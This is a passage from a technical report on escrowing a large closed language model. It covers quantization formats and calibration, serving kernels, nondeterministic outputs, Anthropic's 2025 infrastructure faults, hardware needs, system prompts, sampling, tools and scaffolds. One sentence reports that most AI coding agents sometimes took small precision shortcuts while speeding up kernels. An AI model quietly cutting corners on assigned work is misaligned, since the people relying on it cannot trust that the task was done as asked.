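For example, the weights 0.62, −0.31, 0.04 and −0.70 can be stored as integers from −7 to 7, which fit in four bits. The weight with the largest magnitude should map to an end of that range, so the scale is 0.70/7 = 0.1. The stored integers are 6, −3, 0 and −7, and multiplying them by the scale gives 0.6, −0.3, 0 and −0.7. The integers alone don't determine the weights, since a scale of 0.2 would double every weight.

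If a fifth weight of 3.5 joins the group, the scale rises to 0.5. The other four weights become 0.5, −0.5, 0 and −0.5, which erases the difference between −0.31 and −0.70. Modern formats give each small block of weights its own scale so that one large value reduces precision only within its block.

Formats with the same number of bits differ in how they do this. K3's experts use MXFP4, an industry standard. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) describes it as blocks of 32 numbers that share one 8-bit scale, with each number stored as a 4-bit floating-point value between −6 and 6. According to *QATFactory* (2026), a program for training models in these formats, NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and adds a scale for the whole tensor. Q4_K, one of llama.cpp's formats, groups 256 weights into eight sub-blocks, each with its own scale and offset, and then quantizes the scales and offsets too.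 Before scaling, the four bits 1111 stand for −6 in MXFP4, 15 in Q4_K and −1 as an ordinary signed integer. A beneficiary told only that a file contains "4-bit weights" therefore wouldn't know how to read it.

The number of bits per weight sets the size of the deposit. For 2.8 trillion weights the sums are:

| Bits per weight | Bytes per weight | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 5.6 terabytes |
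| 8 | 1 | 2.8 terabytes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.4 terabytes |

Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, on the day of release, that K3's published files take 1.56 terabytes. This is more than 4 bits per weight would take, partly because MXFP4 stores an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. By hudabey's count, 2.72 trillion of the weights belong to experts in MXFP4 and take about 1.45 terabytes. The rest of the model, including the attention layers and the router, is in BF16, a 16-bit format, and takes the remaining 0.11 terabytes. Such mixtures are common, and a deposit needs to list the format of every tensor.

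### Calibration and training with rounding in view

Rounding each weight to its nearest available value is not always best for the model. Suppose two weights are both 0.14, the scale is 0.1, and the inputs they multiply are usually equal. With inputs of 1 and 1, the correct sum is 0.28. Rounding both weights to the nearest value, 0.1, gives 0.20. Rounding one down and the other up gives 0.30, which is closer even though one weight is now further from its true value.

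Choosing this way requires knowing what the inputs usually look like, so the developer runs sample text through the model and records them. This is calibration. As *QuantForge* (2026) describes it, GPTQ, a widely used method, picks the rounded weights Ŵ that minimise the average of

‖X(W − Ŵ)ᵀ‖²

where W holds the original weights and X the recorded inputs. In words, it minimises the error in the layer's results, and after rounding some weights it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Two developers who start from the same model and the same format but use different sample text will end up with different files.

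Another approach, quantization-aware training, rounds the weights at each training step before using them, so the model learns weights that still work after rounding. Moonshot trained K3 this way, with MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations (the intermediate values that pass between layers), from supervised fine-tuning onward, the stage when a model learns from example answers. The rounding in training has to match the rounding in use. Serving software may join several matrices and give them one shared scale, so *QATFactory* calculates the same scale during training.

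Users have argued about whether a 16-bit original of K3 exists. On Moonshot AI's public page for the model, one user objected to releasing the 4-bit version while keeping a 16-bit one locked away, and others replied that the 4-bit version is the model. In a similar thread, *BF16 when?*, one user insisted that no BF16 version exists and another called that impossible. Both sides may be partly right. Quantization-aware training commonly keeps a higher-precision copy of the weights because 4-bit storage would lose the small corrections made at each step, but the finished model computes its answers from the rounded weights. If Moonshot has such a copy, it is useful for further work, but a deposit would have to reproduce the 4-bit files.

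### Files that matched their recipe and did not work

Patodiya's census of the Ollama library, which found the files without a pre-tokenizer name, measured how often published quantized files fail completely. It covered 305 files of at most 8 gigabytes each, from 35 variants of 15 model lines. Patodiya tested each file on 15 easy programming tasks, chosen because 23 working versions of one model had solved all of them, then retested the suspected failures on a full benchmark of 164 tasks. A file counted as non-functional if it solved at most two of the 15 tasks and under a tenth of the 164, while a higher-precision version of the same model worked.

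Seven of the 305 files, or 2.3 per cent, were non-functional. Four were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, two were versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and one was Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Six of the seven solved none of the 164 tasks, and the other solved six. All seven ran without crashing and produced text at normal speed. When asked for a simple function, one wrote a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description, but no working code.

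To check whether the files were corrupted, Patodiya downloaded the original weights of five of the seven and quantized them again with the calibration-free recipe indicated in the files' metadata. All five rebuilds matched the library's files tensor for tensor. The four Qwen files had 434 tensors each, and their rebuilt and published versions gave byte-identical answers to all 15 tasks. The library had therefore carried out its recipe exactly for these five files, and the recipe itself produced the broken models. Patodiya did not rebuild the two Llama files because the original weights were behind a licence gate, so the cause of their failure is unknown.

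Patodiya then rebuilt the Qwen files with calibration, keeping the weights, the software and the mixture of formats the same:

| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| q2_K | 0 of 164 | 106–113 |
| q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 |
| q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 |
| q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 |

At the first three levels, the ranges come from two calibration texts, one of Wikipedia articles and one of Python code. Versions calibrated on the Python text solved 6 to 13 more tasks than those calibrated on the Wikipedia text, which matters for a model meant to write code. The range for q3_K_S covers every calibrated version that Patodiya tested, including one from another distributor. The library's 4-bit version solved 132 tasks without calibration. For Phi-3.5-mini, calibration raised the score from 21 to 37 on a slightly newer mixture of formats.

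The failure could not be predicted from the recipe. The same uncalibrated recipe left the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B working, and the calibrated 2-bit version of the 3B model did better than the calibrated 3-bit ones, for reasons Patodiya did not find. The first version of the study wrongly attributed the failure to the library's conversion because it compared the broken files with another distributor's calibrated ones, which were an unsuitable reference.

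An escrow agent who rebuilds the deposited file from the master and gets identical tensors has shown that the file and the recipe match, but not that the model works. Running the model on tasks would have exposed all seven files, and the 15-task screen took a median of about 30 seconds per file. Patodiya also gave further tasks to 66 files that had passed the screen and found none non-functional. The test covers only Python, however, so it would miss a model that had lost its other abilities.

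All seven suspect files were among the 48 in the census that hold a model of at most four billion weights at two or three bits, and none were among the other 257. A frontier developer would be unlikely to serve a flagship model from an untested 2-bit file, but a beneficiary without enough memory for the 4-bit version might make one.

### Large models in 8-bit and 4-bit formats

The evidence on large models at four bits is more reassuring. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026) converted K3's experts from MXFP4 to NVFP4 and most of its attention weights from 16 to 8 bits, without calibration data. *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* used simple rounding to convert the one-trillion-weight Kimi K2.6 from its official 4-bit format to MXFP4, and cut its activations from 16 bits to 4. The scores below are percentages.

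| Model and converter | Test | Official release | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3, NVIDIA | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| K3, NVIDIA | SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| K3, NVIDIA | Tau2-bench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| K3, NVIDIA | MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| K3, NVIDIA | AA-LCR (long documents) | 74.4 | 74.9 |
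| K3, NVIDIA | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| K2.6 | MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.6 | 89.1 |

No score changed by as much as one point, and three of NVIDIA's six rose. Differences this small may be due to chance. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the gap is about one question. The scores differed more between testers than between formats. The official K3 release scored 80.3 on Terminal-Bench in NVIDIA's test and 88.3 in Moonshot's, which used Moonshot's own agent program.

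The official releases in these comparisons already had 4-bit experts, however, so the table shows the effect of replacing one 4-bit format with another, not how much a model trained without rounding would lose in going from 16 bits to 4. The evidence on that loss is thinner and comes from smaller models. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) includes results for Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion weights. Its average over eight tests was 72.7 at 16 bits, 70.9 at 3 bits and 58.7 with every expert at 2 bits, so most of the loss came between 3 bits and 2. *ProQuant* (2026), another method for quantizing experts, was tested only on models of up to 35 billion weights because its developers lacked the resources to test larger ones.

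Quantization may harm performance on long tasks more than on short questions. *Mix-Quant* (2026) found that using NVFP4 throughout can substantially harm agents working over long contexts. Using NVFP4 only to read the input, and a more precise format to write the answer, recovered much of the loss on mathematical and long-document tests. NVIDIA's long-document and command-line results for K3 show no such harm, possibly because its training included 4-bit rounding, or because it normally keeps its activations at 8 bits, while NVFP4 commonly cuts them to 4. A developer who quantizes a closed model for its own service will have tested it on long tasks, but a beneficiary who quantizes it differently has to repeat those tests.

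Converted weights may also need different code. NVIDIA's version of K3 runs only with a vLLM patch that, among other things, corrects a scale for the SiTU function when the experts are in NVFP4. NVIDIA tested it on one development build of vLLM. A beneficiary who changed the format during an emergency would probably have to write such a patch without the developer's help.

### Which copy to deposit

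The developer can deposit the full-precision master, the format its live service uses, or both. The live format is the most direct way to reach grade 2, because the beneficiary runs the same rounded weights as the original service and needs no conversion. However, it suits particular chips. If the beneficiary has others, it must convert weights that have already lost precision, and conversion cannot restore that precision. When 152334H converted the leaked Mistral model's 5-bit weights to 16-bit, the larger file worked with more software, but the model's quality stayed at the 5-bit level.

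If the escrow holds only the master, the beneficiary can convert it to any format but would have to do the quantizing itself. It could repeat the mistake behind the Qwen files, or produce a model that behaves a little differently from the one it tested. It could also run the master as it is, which takes about four times the memory of the 4-bit version. That might still not match the original, because a model trained to account for rounding has only served users in its rounded form.

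Depositing both the master and the live format costs little. For a model of K3's size, the two come to about 7.2 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk. Developers already publish such pairs, and vLLM (2026) supported the Chinese model MiniMax M3 in both BF16 and an 8-bit format from its first day. The beneficiary can start with the live format and keep the master for new hardware. Further training also usually starts from a master, though LMSYS reports raising K3's score on a mathematics competition from 43.3 to 76.7 per cent by training a small set of added weights on top of the 4-bit release.

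The two copies need a conversion recipe to connect them:

- the quantizing program, at the exact version and with every option;
- the list of formats, tensor by tensor, including block sizes and any shared scales;
- the calibration text, or the statistics that the program drew from it.

The calibration text could be awkward to hand over if it came from customers' conversations. The statistics computed from it are enough to repeat some recipes, such as llama.cpp's, and reveal much less about those conversations. The escrow agent can also use the recipe to check that the developer's master and live copies come from the same model. If applying the recipe to the master reproduces every tensor in the live copy, they do, and the agent can go on to test whether that model works.

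## The software and hardware that run the model

The right code and number formats specify the arithmetic, but the beneficiary also needs software that performs it on real chips at a usable speed. Kimi K3 runs through 93 attention layers and 92 expert layers to produce a single token. LMSYS reports that the first working version in SGLang generated 44 tokens per second for one user, and that fifteen rounds of tuning raised this to 113 without changing the weights.

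### Kernels, caches and batches

Engineers fuse several of a layer's operations into one inference kernel, because launching a separate kernel for each multiplication, addition or rescaling takes time and requires every intermediate result to be written to memory and read back. vLLM does this for K3's most common type of attention layer. The expert layers need kernels that pick the 16 highest-scoring experts out of 896, multiply by their 4-bit weights and combine the results. No existing expert kernel worked for K3 without changes, because K3's experts use the unusual SiTU function and work on shorter lists of numbers than the rest of the model.

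The serving engine spreads this work over many chips because no chip has nearly enough memory for K3. For example, it can cut every matrix into eight slices and give one slice to each of eight chips. Each chip computes part of every result, and the chips add their parts together over fast links before the next step starts. The engine can also place whole experts or whole layers on different chips. LMSYS got its largest speed gain, 28 of the 68 extra tokens per second, from faster exchanges between chips.

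The engine first processes the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decode. It caches a record of each token so that attention can use earlier tokens without recomputing everything. In K3, 24 of the attention layers keep such a record, at about 27 kilobytes per token. The other 69 keep a fixed-size running summary, which takes about 54 megabytes per conversation on each chip when eight chips share the model.

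The engine can reuse the cache when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, such as a shared system prompt. Moonshot AI reports that more than 90 per cent of the input for coding work on its own service comes from the cache. It charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached input and $3.00 for other input, so at 90 per cent the average input price is $0.57. vLLM leaves this reuse off by default for K3, so a beneficiary who omitted the launch option that enables it would get correct answers at a much higher cost.

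Batching, which means computing the next token for many users in one pass, saves even more. On NVIDIA's GB300 chips, vLLM generates 118 tokens per second for a single user using sixteen chips, or about 7 per chip. When configured for many simultaneous users, it generates more than 2,000 tokens per second per chip.

### Draft models

Many services add a small draft model that guesses the next several tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which takes little longer than producing one token, and the engine keeps the guesses that come before the first one the large model rejects. In vLLM's K3 setup, the draft model guesses seven tokens at a time. The large model accepts about 4.7 tokens per step on coding and 2.6 on creative writing, and single-user speed rises from 118 to 370 tokens per second.

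The check can leave the large model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the large model gives token A a probability of 60 per cent and token B 40, while the draft model gives them 80 and 20. In the simplest version of the rule, the engine accepts a guess with a probability equal to the large model's probability for that token divided by the draft model's, and always accepts it if the ratio is above one. So it accepts A three times in four and B every time. A comes out in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent of cases. In the 20 per cent of cases where the engine rejects A, it draws from the tokens to which the draft model gave too low a probability, here only B. B comes out in 40 per cent of cases, 20 from accepted guesses and 20 from these replacements.

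A missing draft model therefore makes the service slower but no less accurate. Outsiders can train a replacement, as they did for K3. One replacement, *Kimi-K3 DSpark*, was trained on about 150,000 samples with answers regenerated by K3, according to its notes, because a draft model has to learn the token choices of the exact model it serves. A beneficiary could do the same once the large model was running, but during an emergency it would have better uses for its chips, so the developer of a closed model should deposit its own draft model.

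### Settings that change the answers

Some engine settings save memory or time by giving up precision, and an engineer in a hurry may not notice which ones.

| Choice | Purpose | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the model, batching | Memory and cost | Tiny rounding differences |
| Reusing the cache | Cost | Tiny rounding differences |
| Draft model with exact checking | Speed | Tiny rounding differences |
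| 8-bit cache instead of 16-bit | Longer or more conversations | Some loss of precision |
| Different precision for activations | Use of other chips | Small changes in every layer |
| Approximate search for the likeliest tokens | Speed | May miss the best token |

The chip can determine the precision of a model's activations. SGLang's deployment guide for K3 uses 8-bit activations, the format K3 was trained for, on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and 16-bit activations on the older H100 and H200. The guide advises users to recheck accuracy after turning on memory-saving options, and warns that nobody has re-measured accuracy for any of its recipes.

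A setting can also make some requests impossible. The launch command in AMD (2026), a guide to running K3 on the company's MI355X chips, limits each request to 16,384 tokens, 1/64 of the model's maximum. AMD meant the command for a first check of correctness, but a beneficiary who used it for daily work could not fit long documents into a request. The deposit should include the live service's full launch configuration and the reason for any setting that reduces precision.

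### Why identical weights give different answers

The rounding differences in the table arise because a computer keeps a fixed number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

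Kernels change the order of additions to save time. A kernel may compute a long sum on one part of the chip, or divide it among several parts and add the subtotals. The choice often depends on the size of the matrices, which depends on how many requests are in the batch. The grid operator's question can therefore produce slightly different token scores at 9 a.m. than at 3 a.m., even at a temperature of zero, where the engine always takes the highest-scoring token.

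The difference changes the model's choice of token only when two tokens are nearly tied. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched runs of five models with a repeatable reference and found that batching changed 0.3 to 1.3 per cent of tokens. After the first changed token, the model is continuing a different text. If each token had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of changing, only 37 per cent of 200-token answers would come out identical.

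In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through an eight-billion-weight Llama model one at a time, then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but they rarely matched again after diverging.

An engine can avoid the problem by using kernels that always add numbers in the same order, which both vLLM and SGLang now offer, but these kernels are slower. In tests by Gond and colleagues, a server handling eleven requests normally produced 931 tokens per second, but only 415 when one of them needed a repeatable answer, because the slower kernels then applied to the whole batch.

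LLM-42 keeps the fast kernels and checks their output by recomputing recent tokens in groups of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. It releases tokens to the user only after the check. If a token differs, the engine goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no rollback, and requests that don't need repeatable answers can skip the check.

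*MarginGate* reduces the checking further by recomputing a token only when the two highest scores are close. It made every answer repeatable in its tests while checking 15 per cent of tokens for one model, 19 per cent for another and 50 per cent for a third. Chu and colleagues set the threshold by trial on sample problems, so an unusual prompt could still produce an answer that changes between runs. The largest model they tested had 14 billion weights. A model like K3 would also need a way to restore its running summary after each correction. SGLang's developers had to build one for draft models.

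Outputs are repeatable only when the kernels and settings stay the same. If the beneficiary's chips differ from the developer's, both systems can be repeatable and still give different answers. If the chips and software match, the developer could record answers in a repeatable mode and the beneficiary could require exactly the same text from its own system. Otherwise the comparison has to allow for chance, using the statistical tests in the section on testing.

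### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Natural variation in a model's answers also hides real faults. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic was then running Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), published by Anthropic, traced the complaints to three separate faults.

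The earliest fault began on 5 August, when the service started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different context length. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused another fault. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), it corrupted some answers from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The Decoder reported that users saw odd characters and broken code.

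The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Before drawing a token, a service often keeps only the highest-scoring candidates. Anthropic used a fast, approximate way of finding them, and a hidden bug in the compiler for TPUs caused errors in this step. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave degraded answers for almost two weeks, even though its weights were intact.

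On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had identified all the root causes. It had fixed some of the problems earlier. The faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different chips, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. In passages that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explained that its evaluations had missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations in which users saw the faults.

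Anthropic had the source code, the chips, the original model and the engineers who built the system. A beneficiary would have none of those engineers and perhaps no correct version to compare with. But a frozen copy on one type of chip has fewer sources of faults, because nobody is changing the routing or deploying new code every week. Most of the risk comes during the rebuild, when everything is new at once.

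The deposit can reduce that risk by including tests for individual kernels, each with recorded inputs, the correct outputs and the largest acceptable difference. Anthropic's own evaluations showed that whole-model benchmarks are a poor substitute. Mike Hearn, in a comment InfoQ quotes, pointed out that the test Anthropic published for the compiler bug printed its results without checking them. Better checks may have helped Anthropic quickly rule out its inference layer when users complained again in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to changes in Anthropic's products.

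### How many chips a 2.8-trillion-weight model needs

At exactly 4 bits per weight, K3 would take 1.4 terabytes. NVIDIA's B300 and AMD's MI355X each have 288 gigabytes of memory, so five of either would hold it. The published files take 1.56 terabytes, so they need six accelerators, and the smallest published recipes use eight.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips that would hold 1.56 TB | Chips in a published recipe |
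|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 (vLLM) |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 6 | 8 (AMD) |
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 (SGLang) or 32 (NVIDIA) |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 (Hyperstack) |

AMD's breakdown shows where the extra memory goes. Each of the eight chips holds its own copy of some smaller parts of the model, so together they store 1.64 terabytes of weights, about two-thirds of their memory. The cache for one conversation of a million tokens takes another 5 per cent of each chip's memory. The remaining 29 per cent would fit about five more such conversations, but the kernels also need some of it as working space. In the simplest arrangement, all eight chips store the same cache. SGLang can instead divide the cache among them by token position, which according to LMSYS makes room for almost eight times as much text.

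To run K3 efficiently, Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators, eight times the minimum. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token, less than 4 per cent of the total, but all the experts must stay in memory because the next token may need any of them. When eight chips serve only a few people, most of the weights they hold are therefore idle.

Fewer weights sit idle when the model runs on more chips and serves more users. When eight chips divide each matrix among them, each chip holds an eighth of every one of the 896 experts in a layer. With 64 chips, each can hold 14 complete experts per layer, and tokens from many users reach the same expert together, so a kernel can process them in one batch. But at each of the 92 expert layers, tokens then have to travel to the chips that hold their experts and back, which is fast only if very fast links connect all 64 chips.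 Moonshot calls such a group a supernode. A 64-chip test in SGLang's guide reached about 3,000 tokens per second per chip.

The recommended 64 chips are thus meant for serving many people cheaply. A beneficiary that wants to check the deposit, or to support a small team of analysts, can manage with eight suitable chips. Older chips also work. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 H100s, although vLLM's stated minimum hardware at launch included only newer chips. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. The machines cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use.

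### When the beneficiary has different chips

A kernel written for one chip family usually won't run on another, or will run slowly. Kernels also need specific versions of the software beneath them. vLLM's K3 package for NVIDIA chips requires version 13 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and a driver numbered 580 or later. At launch vLLM offered only container images, which bundle a program with the packages it depends on, because K3 support relied on several unreleased packages. A beneficiary without a network connection could not download any of this, so the deposit should hold the image, its source code, the compilers and the driver installers.

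If the chips themselves differ, the parties can deposit kernels for several chip families. This takes little extra work for a developer that already serves its model on more than one, as Anthropic does, but it covers only the chips that developer uses. Amazon and Google design Trainium and TPUs mainly for their own data centres, so the NVIDIA version would probably be the useful one for a foreign government. Each extra family also needs separate testing, and some ports may be less complete than others. The recipes in SGLang's guide for running K3 on Huawei's Ascend chips, for example, don't yet support tool calling, so the grid operator's model could chat on those chips but not look up a fault.

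They can also port the software in advance to whatever hardware the beneficiary owns, as the engine developers did for K3. The K3 port depended on seeing the design early and testing real checkpoints, according to vLLM (2026). A port can work very well. On the GPQA Diamond science test, K3 scored 93.9 per cent in vLLM's run and 93.5 per cent in Moonshot AI's, a gap of less than one question. For a closed model, somebody would have to see the code and weights before any release. The escrow agent is not allowed to use the deposit, so the developer would have to do the work itself or admit a vetted contractor to its premises. Every new version of the model might need another port.

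Coding agents are making it easier to port model software to new chips. Moonshot AI gave several models up to 24 hours each to speed up K3's kernels on NVIDIA chips and on another vendor's. K3 did about as well as Claude Fable 5. Most of the models sometimes took small shortcuts in precision, which Moonshot judged acceptable, but a beneficiary would need reference outputs to judge this. People can also work fast from existing code. After Moonshot published its attention kernel, an independent developer, Shikhar Mishra, tuned it for the H100, and vLLM's team took a day to confirm the improvements on newer chips.

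The simplest choice is to place matching hardware with the deposit, so that the developer's own software image runs unchanged. Chips are expensive and lose value as newer ones appear, and buying them may require an export licence from the same state that could cut off the model. But chips already in the beneficiary's country are much harder to withdraw than access to a service.

These choices can be combined. For a model of K3's size, eight matching chips would be enough to run the original software and produce correct outputs at any time. The beneficiary's engineers could then port the kernels to a larger, different set of machines and compare every layer with the working copy. The port would not need to be fast at first, since SGLang's untuned version of K3 generated text at 44 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

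## System prompts, sampling settings, tools and scaffolds

An engine that computes every token correctly can still serve the grid operator badly if it lacks the instructions, settings and programs that the live service adds to the model. Most of these are short text files, and nobody can work them out from the weights.

### The system prompt

A single line of a system prompt can change how well a model works. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out on 20 April.

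An engineer rebuilding a service might well add such a line, or one that asks the model for a plan before it starts. OpenAI tells customers who build agents around one of its coding models to delete requests for an upfront plan or progress reports, because these can make the model stop before it finishes the job.

The deposit needs the exact system prompt for each model and product, and any text that software inserts into it, such as the date. A bank that sends its own system prompt through the developer's interface already has that text and needs only what the developer adds.

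### Sampling settings and reasoning effort

The temperature formula gives every token in the vocabulary some chance of being chosen. Many services then apply top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. Suppose the next word of the grid operator's answer has four candidates and p is 0.95. The table gives probabilities in per cent.

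| Token | Temperature 1 | After top-p | Temperature 0.5 | After top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
| B | 25 | 26.0 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| C | 11 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

At temperature 1, tokens A, B and C together reach 96 per cent, so the engine drops D and rescales the other three to total 100 per cent. At temperature 0.5, A and B alone reach the top-p cutoff, so the engine drops C too. Some engines apply top-p before temperature, which would leave C with a chance of about 3 per cent at temperature 0.5. The deposit therefore has to record the order in which the engine applies these settings as well as their values.

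Even D's 4 per cent matters, because the engine draws a token at every step. If unlikely tokens together had a 4 per cent chance at each step of a 500-token answer, an engine without top-p would pick about 20 of them. Moonshot AI now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when its Kimi models reason before answering, because many of the odd scores users had reported came from misused settings.

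Reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before it answers. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at four effort levels on CORE-Bench, 39 tasks that require an agent to reproduce a published result from the paper's code and data. It scored 92.3 per cent at low effort, 94.9 at medium and 97.4 at the two highest levels. Each step up is a single task, so chance could explain the pattern. But users noticed when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium on 4 March 2026. Anthropic's own tests had shown only slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but it restored the old default on 7 April because users complained that the product felt less intelligent.

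An effort level such as "high" is no use to a beneficiary that does not know what the service does with it. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares agents on shared tests, OpenAI does not publish the token budgets behind its effort levels. The depositor should record how each level changes the model's input and what limits the engine enforces.

### Tools the model practised with

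A tool definition has a name, a list of parameters and a description. The grid operator has its own tool for searching fault logs, which the model uses by following the description. But the model may have practised throughout its training with a developer's standard tools, such as those for editing a file or running a command.

In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how much training with one set of tools ties a model to that set. They trained small models on household chores in a text simulation with 13 tools, then renamed the tools and merged them into five. The call `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The prompt described the new tools, and the available actions stayed the same.

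After the change, a model with seven billion weights that had been trained with only one-line tool descriptions completed 2.7 per cent of the chores, compared with 13.5 per cent for the same model without this training. A version trained by another method got the format wrong in 81 per cent of its calls, often by calling tools that did not exist, such as GoTo. The model adapted better when it was trained with detailed descriptions and a list of the valid tools at every step, though its score still fell from 86.9 to 69.6 per cent.

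Kim and colleagues also tried giving a model the detailed descriptions only after training, which recovered little of the benefit. A smaller model scored 67.6 per cent this way and 75.9 per cent after some further training, still about six points below a model trained with the descriptions from the start. Frontier models are far larger, are trained on far more tools, and probably handle renamed tools better.

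Larger models show a milder form of the same dependence. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), GPT models tend to edit code with a command called apply_patch, which requires changes in a particular format. xAI's Grok-4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files but better with separate ones. It also did better without line numbers, which help most other models. OpenAI advises people building their own scaffolds to use its apply_patch tool, and calls updating the tools "a major lever for getting the most performance". In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), the tools changed along with the model during training. Removing the new tools and automatic checks afterwards lowered performance by up to 7.7 points with the weights unchanged.

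### The loop, the history and the sandbox

The scaffold adds a tool result to the conversation on each turn, so the conversation grows until the model finishes or reaches a limit. If each test run prints 6,000 tokens, twenty runs nearly fill a 128,000-token context. A scaffold can replace the oldest fifteen results with 50-token placeholders, which frees about 89,000 tokens. It can also ask the model to summarise the early part of the conversation.

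Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built one scaffold with interchangeable parts and tested it in 176 settings, on four models and two sets of coding tasks. Trimming the context helped most when the context was small, mainly because it prevented failures from overflow. The most efficient method was to replace old results first and summarise only when necessary. Letting the models fetch removed text again did not improve accuracy because they seldom did so. A beneficiary with fewer chips than the developer may have to accept a shorter context, and would then depend on the trimming rules more than the original service did.

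Mistakes in trimming a model's context are hard to spot. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

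The agent runs its commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment whose resource limits also affect results. Anthropic ran one Claude model on the same command-line tasks under six resource settings, from strict limits to none. The success rate rose as the limits loosened, since under strict limits a brief spike in memory use can kill a program that would otherwise have finished. The deposit should record the sandbox's memory, processor and time limits along with its software.

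### One model under several scaffolds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects other researchers' published results on prompting, tools, scaffolds and similar techniques. It expresses each gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. The experiments used models far weaker than current ones.

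For escrow, the most useful newer comparisons test a strong model in both its developer's scaffold and someone else's. The table takes results from Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard for command-line tasks, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), and Nadgir and colleagues. In SWE-bench Pro, an agent changes real software projects and hidden tests check the work. Scores are percentages of tasks solved.

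| Model | Test | Developer's scaffold | Other scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.4 (Codex CLI) | 78.2 (Terminus 2) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.1 (Claude Code) | 80.4 (Terminus 2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 55.4 (Claude Code) | 45.9 (SEAL) |
| GPT-5.4 | CORE-Bench | 94.9 (Codex CLI) | 84.6 (OpenCode), 51.3 (CORE-Agent) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CORE-Bench | 92.3 (Claude Code) | 82.1 (OpenCode), 100 (CORE-Agent) |

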